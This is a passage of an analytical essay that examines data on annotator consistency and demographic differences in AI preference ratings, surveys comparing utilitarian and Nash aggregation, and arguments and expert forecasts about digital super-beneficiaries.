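PluriHarms includes three pairs of prompts that, according to its researchers, make the same request in different words. In 17% of comparisons, the same person's harm ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Inattention probably doesn't fully explain these differences, since the dataset excludes people who failed attention checks, but three pairs are a small sample.

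A fixed cutoff for inconsistency also affects people differently depending on how much of the scale they use. With a 15-point cutoff, someone who rates every prompt between 90 and 100 can never count as inconsistent, while someone who uses the whole scale easily can. Ghafouri and colleagues compared fixed and personal cutoffs on 3,000 pairs of similar PluriHarms ratings. With the 15-point cutoff, 37% of the pairs counted as inconsistent, compared with 31% when the cutoff was one standard deviation of each person's own differences and 15% when it was two.

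### The inconsistency ratio

For their best-known results, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure that allows for how widely each person's scores vary:

1. Sort the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and keep the labels on which three language models agree.
2. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, calculate the variance of the person's scores within the theme.
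3. Draw random sets of the same size from all of that person's ratings, and calculate their average variance.
4. Divide the first variance by the second.

A ratio well below 1 means that a person scores prompts on the same theme similarly. A ratio near 1 means that their scores vary about as much within a theme as across random prompts. Using a wide range of scores doesn't in itself raise the ratio, because stretching all of a person's scores multiplies both variances by the same factor.

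However, a high ratio can reflect careful judgment rather than inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains five prompts, from borderline to horrific. One person gives all five 100 and has a ratio of zero. Another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and could easily have a ratio near 1, even if they would give the same scores next week. The first person also has the higher average, which may help explain why people with lower ratios tended to rate prompts as more harmful (a correlation of −0.65).

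Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out high-inconsistency annotators changes the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Their detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13-point figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators (13.2 points). Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

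The figure for labels comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and labeled a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11 (7%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Removing a random half of the annotators would presumably change a few labels too.

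An 11% change still matters if the labels determine what a chatbot refuses to do. But it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, which seems more useful for identifying extreme raters because it directly tests whether a person's scores are stable. They estimate that each person needs at least 15 to 20 repeated items.

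### Groups, scales and disagreement

Developers also decide whose ratings to collect and how to combine them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), tested several of these decisions with 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness, emotional awareness, sensitivity and stereotypical bias, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each answer had about three raters on average, and raters disagreed in 85% of cases. With three raters, changing one rating from 1 to 5 raises the average by 1.3 points, a third of the scale's range.

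Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals for emotional awareness, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants. These percentages come from a model of the odds of giving a higher rating, so they probably aren't differences in average scores. If 50% of White participants gave an answer at least a 4, 44% higher odds would mean that 59% of Black participants did. The results compare how high each group's ratings were, not how widely they varied.

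The researchers then trained seven language models on ratings from different groups, using DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings outscored those trained on Black participants' ratings by a similar margin. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. So the group that supplies the feedback has a modest effect on the model, though GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may reflect some groups' judgments more than others'.

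Ali and colleagues also used the toxicity ratings to compare different scales and different ways of handling disagreement. A larger negative number means a bigger reduction in toxicity compared with the untrained models:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings removed | −0.198 |
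| Five-point scale, average rating | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority rating | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, first person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

The shorter scales came from merging the original five-point ratings, so the experiment shows roughly how much information is lost when extreme and moderate ratings count the same, but not how people would behave if they had fewer options. The three-point version treats "agree" and "strongly agree" alike, yet it kept 93% of the reduction in toxicity. A developer worried about people who always choose the ends of the scale might consider that a small loss.

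Averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, and considerably better than taking the majority. If two people give an answer a 2 and a third gives it a 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3, so averaging preserves the influence of the person who disagrees strongly. The poor result for unanimous ratings is less surprising because only about 15% of answers had them. The experiment measured toxicity, not how much the raters benefited, so it can't show whether the person who gave the 5 deserved that influence.

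### Extreme response style

Survey researchers use the term extreme response style for a tendency to choose the ends of a scale whatever the question. Ali and colleagues cite Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010), who found that a scale's format affects how often people do this. Ali and colleagues also cite evidence of the opposite habit, avoiding the ends in favor of the middle.

If one demographic group had this style more often than another, averaging would give that group extra influence even if both groups cared equally. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about answers A and B. The first group gives its favourite a 5 and the other answer a 1, while the second gives its favourite a 4 and the other a 2. The first group's favourite then wins with an average of 3.5 against 2.5. Each group's ratings average 3, so comparing those averages, as Ali and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal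 the difference.

Raj's test of six characteristics in PRISM comes closer, because it covers slopes as well as baselines. Age, region, education, political orientation and English fluency had no clear effect on either. Gender clearly affected only baselines, and it explained less than 2% of the differences. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly found that demographic and psychological characteristics explained little or none of the differences in inconsistency ratios. These results suggest that how someone uses a scale is mostly an individual matter, which fits the differences between annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*. But slopes and inconsistency ratios don't measure how often people choose the ends of a scale, and PRISM includes only English speakers, so these results are weak evidence about differences between cultures.

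A developer therefore can't correct for response style with one adjustment per gender or region. Each person needs their own adjustment, which requires a stable identifier and several ratings from that person. In Raj's tests, individual adjustments improved predictions once a person had given at least five ratings, but made predictions worse when the person had given only around three.

### Range and stakes

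Noise and habit are the easiest explanations to check when a rater's scores span a wide range. Repeating items can reveal noise, and someone who uses both ends of the scale for every topic, from recipes to medical advice, probably does so out of habit. A real difference in stakes is harder to establish, because raters use a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" to score how good an answer is, not how much they stand to gain from it.

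Suppose a wheelchair user and a transport enthusiast both ask for a step-free route across a city, and both rate a wrong answer 5 and a correct one 95. The wrong answer could strand the wheelchair user, while the enthusiast is only curious. Their ratings wouldn't show this difference even if each person's range were perfectly stable. A wheelchair user who avoids extreme scores might rate the same answers 40 and 60, a narrower range than the enthusiast's despite the higher stakes.

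PRISM would allow a partial test. Participants had some conversations about things that were important to them and others about anything they liked, so researchers could hold a person's rating habits constant and check whether that person's ratings covered a wider range when the topic mattered more. But the range might also be wider because models are less consistent on personal or moral topics, and researchers would still learn little about how one person's stakes compare with another's.

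To compare how much is at stake for different people, researchers would need information beyond the ratings, such as what happens to people after they follow an answer or what they would give up for a better one. These measures have their own biases. Asking how much people would pay understates the stakes for those with little money, and asking how long they would wait understates them for those with little time.

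## Surveys of public judgments and expert forecasts

Even with a perfect measure of what each person has at stake, a developer would have to choose a rule for combining rewards. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked members of the public about cases in which the utilitarian sum and the Nash objective (p = 0) favour different options. The answers are moral judgments, which no later event could prove right or wrong. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked experts to forecast whether conscious computer systems might one day benefit far more than people can. These forecasts could turn out to be wrong, but they concern beings that may never exist.

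### Choosing the best compromise

Moore and colleagues asked people to imagine advising a local health department on three proposals, each of which would affect three equally large groups. Depending on the case, the proposals would cut waiting times, travel times or the cost of a medical visit, or add years to people's lives. In one case, the average cost of a visit would fall by these amounts:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
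|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 17.7 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 67.7 | 21.7 | 1 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |

Proposal Two has the highest average and therefore the highest sum, and Proposal Three scores highest on the Nash objective. Participants had to say which proposal was the "best compromise".

To find such cases, the researchers generated all combinations of the outcomes 1, 51 and 101. The two rules chose differently in only 162 of 19,657 combinations. The main analysis used 18 of these and 11 cases in which the rules agreed. When the researchers instead drew outcomes at random from 1 to 101, the rules disagreed 17% of the time.

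The participants were workers in the United States on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They first had to pass a test on reading charts, which four in five people failed. The survey had four versions, each with 102 participants. One version had a bar chart showing each proposal's total as an area, and another had a three-dimensional chart showing the product as the volume of a box. The third had both charts, and the fourth had neither.

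| Version | Chose the Nash option when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Three-dimensional chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| No chart | 54% | 17% | 42% |

Random guessing would give 33% in every column. People preferred the Nash option by a wide margin in all four versions, even with the bar chart, which the researchers had designed to favour the sum. Many people seem to have struggled without a chart, since they often failed to choose the option that was best under both rules. Moore and colleagues report the same overall pattern for the random outcomes.

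They also gave the cases to five language models, with written explanations of the sum or the product in place of the charts. These are the results for all versions combined:

| Model | Nash option when the rules disagreed | Sum's option when the rules disagreed | Shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 1% | 51% |
| Claude 2.1 | 92% | 2% | 33% |
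| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 11% | 39% |
| davinci-002 | 28% | 39% | 20% |

The best models favoured the Nash option even more strongly than people did, but they found the shared option only about half the time. GPT-4 did well when the researchers asked only for the largest area or volume, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain this. A model that picked the most equal proposal could produce this pattern, since it would be wrong whenever the best proposal was unequal. All five models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

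### Other explanations for the answers

Most people chose the proposal with the highest product, but Moore and colleagues don't claim that anybody was multiplying. When the groups are equal and the outcomes are 1, 51 or 101, the rules can disagree on only one pair of proposals, ties aside. One proposal gives 101 to two groups and 1 to the third, and the other gives 51 to everyone. The Nash option therefore gave every group the same amount in all 18 cases. Someone would have chosen it every time if they just looked for the equal option, cared only about the worst-off group, or used any power mean with p below about 0.53.

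Moore and colleagues report that people also preferred the Nash option when it differed from the one with the highest minimum. But when the only outcomes are 1, 51 and 101, leximin always ranks proposals in the same order as the Nash product, so only the random outcomes can provide evidence against it. The researchers also tried a sum with a penalty for inequality. For two sizes of penalty, it never disagreed with the Nash product, so it explains people's answers equally well.

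A utilitarian could have given the same answers, because dollars and days aren't units of utility. If the benefit of a saving grows with its square root, Proposal Three has a total utility of 21.4 and Proposal Two has 21.1. As Moore and colleagues note, the Nash objective is equivalent to adding up the logarithms of the outcomes. So we can't tell from the survey whether people reject adding up utilities or just think the first $50 matters more than the second.

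The answers also fit the Nash objective only if we measure outcomes as gains over the status quo. Suppose the same numbers are extra years of life, and everyone would otherwise live to 70. Total lifespans are 71, 171 and 171 under the unequal proposal and 121 for everyone under the equal one. The geometric mean of the lifespans is 127.6 under the unequal proposal and 121 under the equal one, so maximising the Nash objective would select the option that most people rejected.

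The wording of the question may also have mattered. In a compromise, everyone usually gives something up, so people might answer differently if asked which proposal would do the most good.

The 18 cases don't include a utility monster. Moore and colleagues criticize the sum for giving too much influence to small groups with strong opinions, but in these cases the sum favours two groups out of three. A better test would compare $1,000 for one group and $1 for each of the others with $51 for everyone. To test judgments about expensive tastes, researchers could compare $2 for one group and $51 for each of the others with $1 for that group and $101 for each of the others. The first division is better under leximin, and the second is better under the Nash objective.

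Even if better cases ruled out every other explanation, a utilitarian could reply that most people are mistaken. The survey is more useful to a developer who wants to know which rule the public would accept, although it covers only Americans who are good at reading charts.

There doesn't seem to be an independent replication. *Perceptions of Compromise* (2024) addresses the same question, but it is by the same three researchers, Moore, Levine and Choi. The closest later work is *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which repeats an older experiment with AI agents instead of people. In the original, Frohlich and Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students discuss four principles for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average above a guaranteed minimum, or maximize the average within a limit on inequality. The choice determined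 the students' own pay, so they had more at stake than Moore and colleagues' participants, but the four principles didn't include the Nash objective.

### How often the two rules disagree

Moore and colleagues also compared the sum and the product on three existing datasets. The two rules disagreed in 1.5% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, which lists the values for and against actions in everyday dilemmas. They disagreed in 1.0% of cases from NLPositionality, in which people from different demographic groups judge how acceptable an action is, and in 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save. In one comparison of five countries, the sum prioritized saving more characters, while the product prioritized saving humans over pets.

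How the researchers scaled the data may partly explain these low rates. In their examples from Value Kaleidoscope and the Moral Machine, every score lies between 1 and 2, far enough from zero for the geometric mean to behave much like the average. Moore and colleagues describe the rates as ballpark figures.

Bakker and colleagues (2022) trained a model to rank statements by how much people would agree with them, and found little difference between the utilitarian, Nash and Rawlsian objectives.

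### Digital super-beneficiaries

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that computer systems could one day benefit from resources as much as Nozick's monster does. They assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious. Because they find "utility monster" potentially offensive, they use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

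A mind could become a super-beneficiary by thinking faster. Computer chips run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than we do. Such a mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Extra speed costs money, but they expect the gains to be almost proportional to the cost until speeds approach the limits of technology. This mind resembles the long-lived people discussed earlier more than the being that Parfit found impossible to imagine, because each of its subjective years could be quite ordinary.

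More speculatively, digital minds might have more intense experiences than ours. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a moment, as in a fire, but no single meal or mating improves those chances nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures. Designers could give a digital mind pleasures as intense as the worst pains and remove the boredom that makes our pleasures fade with repetition.

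Unlike human brains, digital minds could also expand their hardware. Caviola and Saad suggest they could buy more processors and pay for the electricity. Whether this creates super-beneficiaries depends on how welfare grows with size. If welfare grows faster than cost, a few giant minds would produce the most welfare. If it grows more slowly, many tiny minds would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

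They also include minds with the opposite of expensive tastes, such as a mind that wants only for at least fourteen stars to exist. Such a mind is little threat to anyone else's share, because its preference is already satisfied and giving it more would achieve nothing. Only creating and running more such minds would use up resources.

An online commentary, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, argues that Shulman and Bostrom's paper seems to confuse one being that outweighs humans with many beings that outweigh them together. Shulman and Bostrom define super-beneficiaries as individuals, but the first route to super-beneficiary status they list is that digital minds could reproduce quickly and outnumber us. The criticism is fair, and the difference matters for the choice of p because lowering p reduces the influence of a single mind with enormous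 welfare, but not that of a billion minds that are each no better off than we are.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that people who reject utilitarianism would also face conflicts. If digital minds had an equal claim to a basic income and the government aimed to benefit everyone equally, most of the money would go to those with low living costs. The same sum might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human.

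Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. From a utilitarian perspective, this would be almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. It could also be very good for humans if digital minds made the world vastly richer. If total resources grew a millionfold, 0.01% would be a hundred times everything we have today. The harder problem, as Shulman and Bostrom recognize, is guaranteeing humans their share once digital minds are more numerous and more capable.

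### Expert forecasts

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people about digital minds, which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked what share of all digital minds' welfare would come from super-beneficiaries ten years after the first digital mind is created. The median answer was 7.5%, the mean was 23.1%, and the most common answer was 0%. Not everyone answered every question, and the neighbouring questions had 47 to 52 responses.

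The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave high figures. These figures are shares of welfare, not probabilities that super-beneficiaries will exist. Caviola and Saad counted minds as super-beneficiaries only if they had over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human, so a few could account for a large share. If each had exactly 1,000 times the welfare of an ordinary digital mind, one for every 12,000 or so ordinary minds would produce a share of 7.5%.

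Sceptical respondents doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years of the first one, or that companies would want to, since many smaller systems would be cheaper and easier to manage. Some thought extra computing power might produce finer distinctions between experiences rather than proportionally more welfare. Others questioned whether it makes sense to say that one being has 1,000 times another's capacity for welfare.

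On the other side, respondents noted that welfare has no obvious upper limit and that faster hardware could multiply even ordinary experiences. Some suggested that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects. Utilitarians might also create such minds deliberately. One argument was that super-beneficiaries will account for either almost none of the total or nearly all of it. Someone who thinks the first outcome is 90% likely and the second 10% likely could reasonably answer 0%, the most likely share, or about 10%, the probability-weighted average.

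Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. In a separate question, their median probability of any digital mind by 2040 was 40%, so the typical respondent was describing a scenario they thought would probably not happen. The ten-year limit also excludes super-beneficiaries that might arrive later.

Unlike Shulman and Bostrom's definition, the survey's concerns a mind's total capacity for welfare, not its efficiency. A mind with 2,000 times a human's capacity would count even if it needed a million times the resources, but an efficient mind with ordinary capacity wouldn't, although large numbers of such minds could have a strong claim to resources. Respondents took the prospect of many digital minds more seriously than that of individual minds with enormous capacity. Their median estimates suggest that digital minds' collective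 welfare capacity could match that of a billion humans within five years of the first digital mind's creation.

Caviola and Saad recruited 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who reported no specific expertise. They warn that the group probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Such a bias would raise estimates of how likely digital minds are to exist. Its effect on the answers about super-beneficiaries is less clear, because everyone had to assume that digital minds exist.

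The forecasts also don't measure how respondents would divide resources. Someone who answered 0% might still think that a super-beneficiary should get everything if one existed, and a respondent might want to prevent people from creating super-beneficiaries despite having answered 90%.
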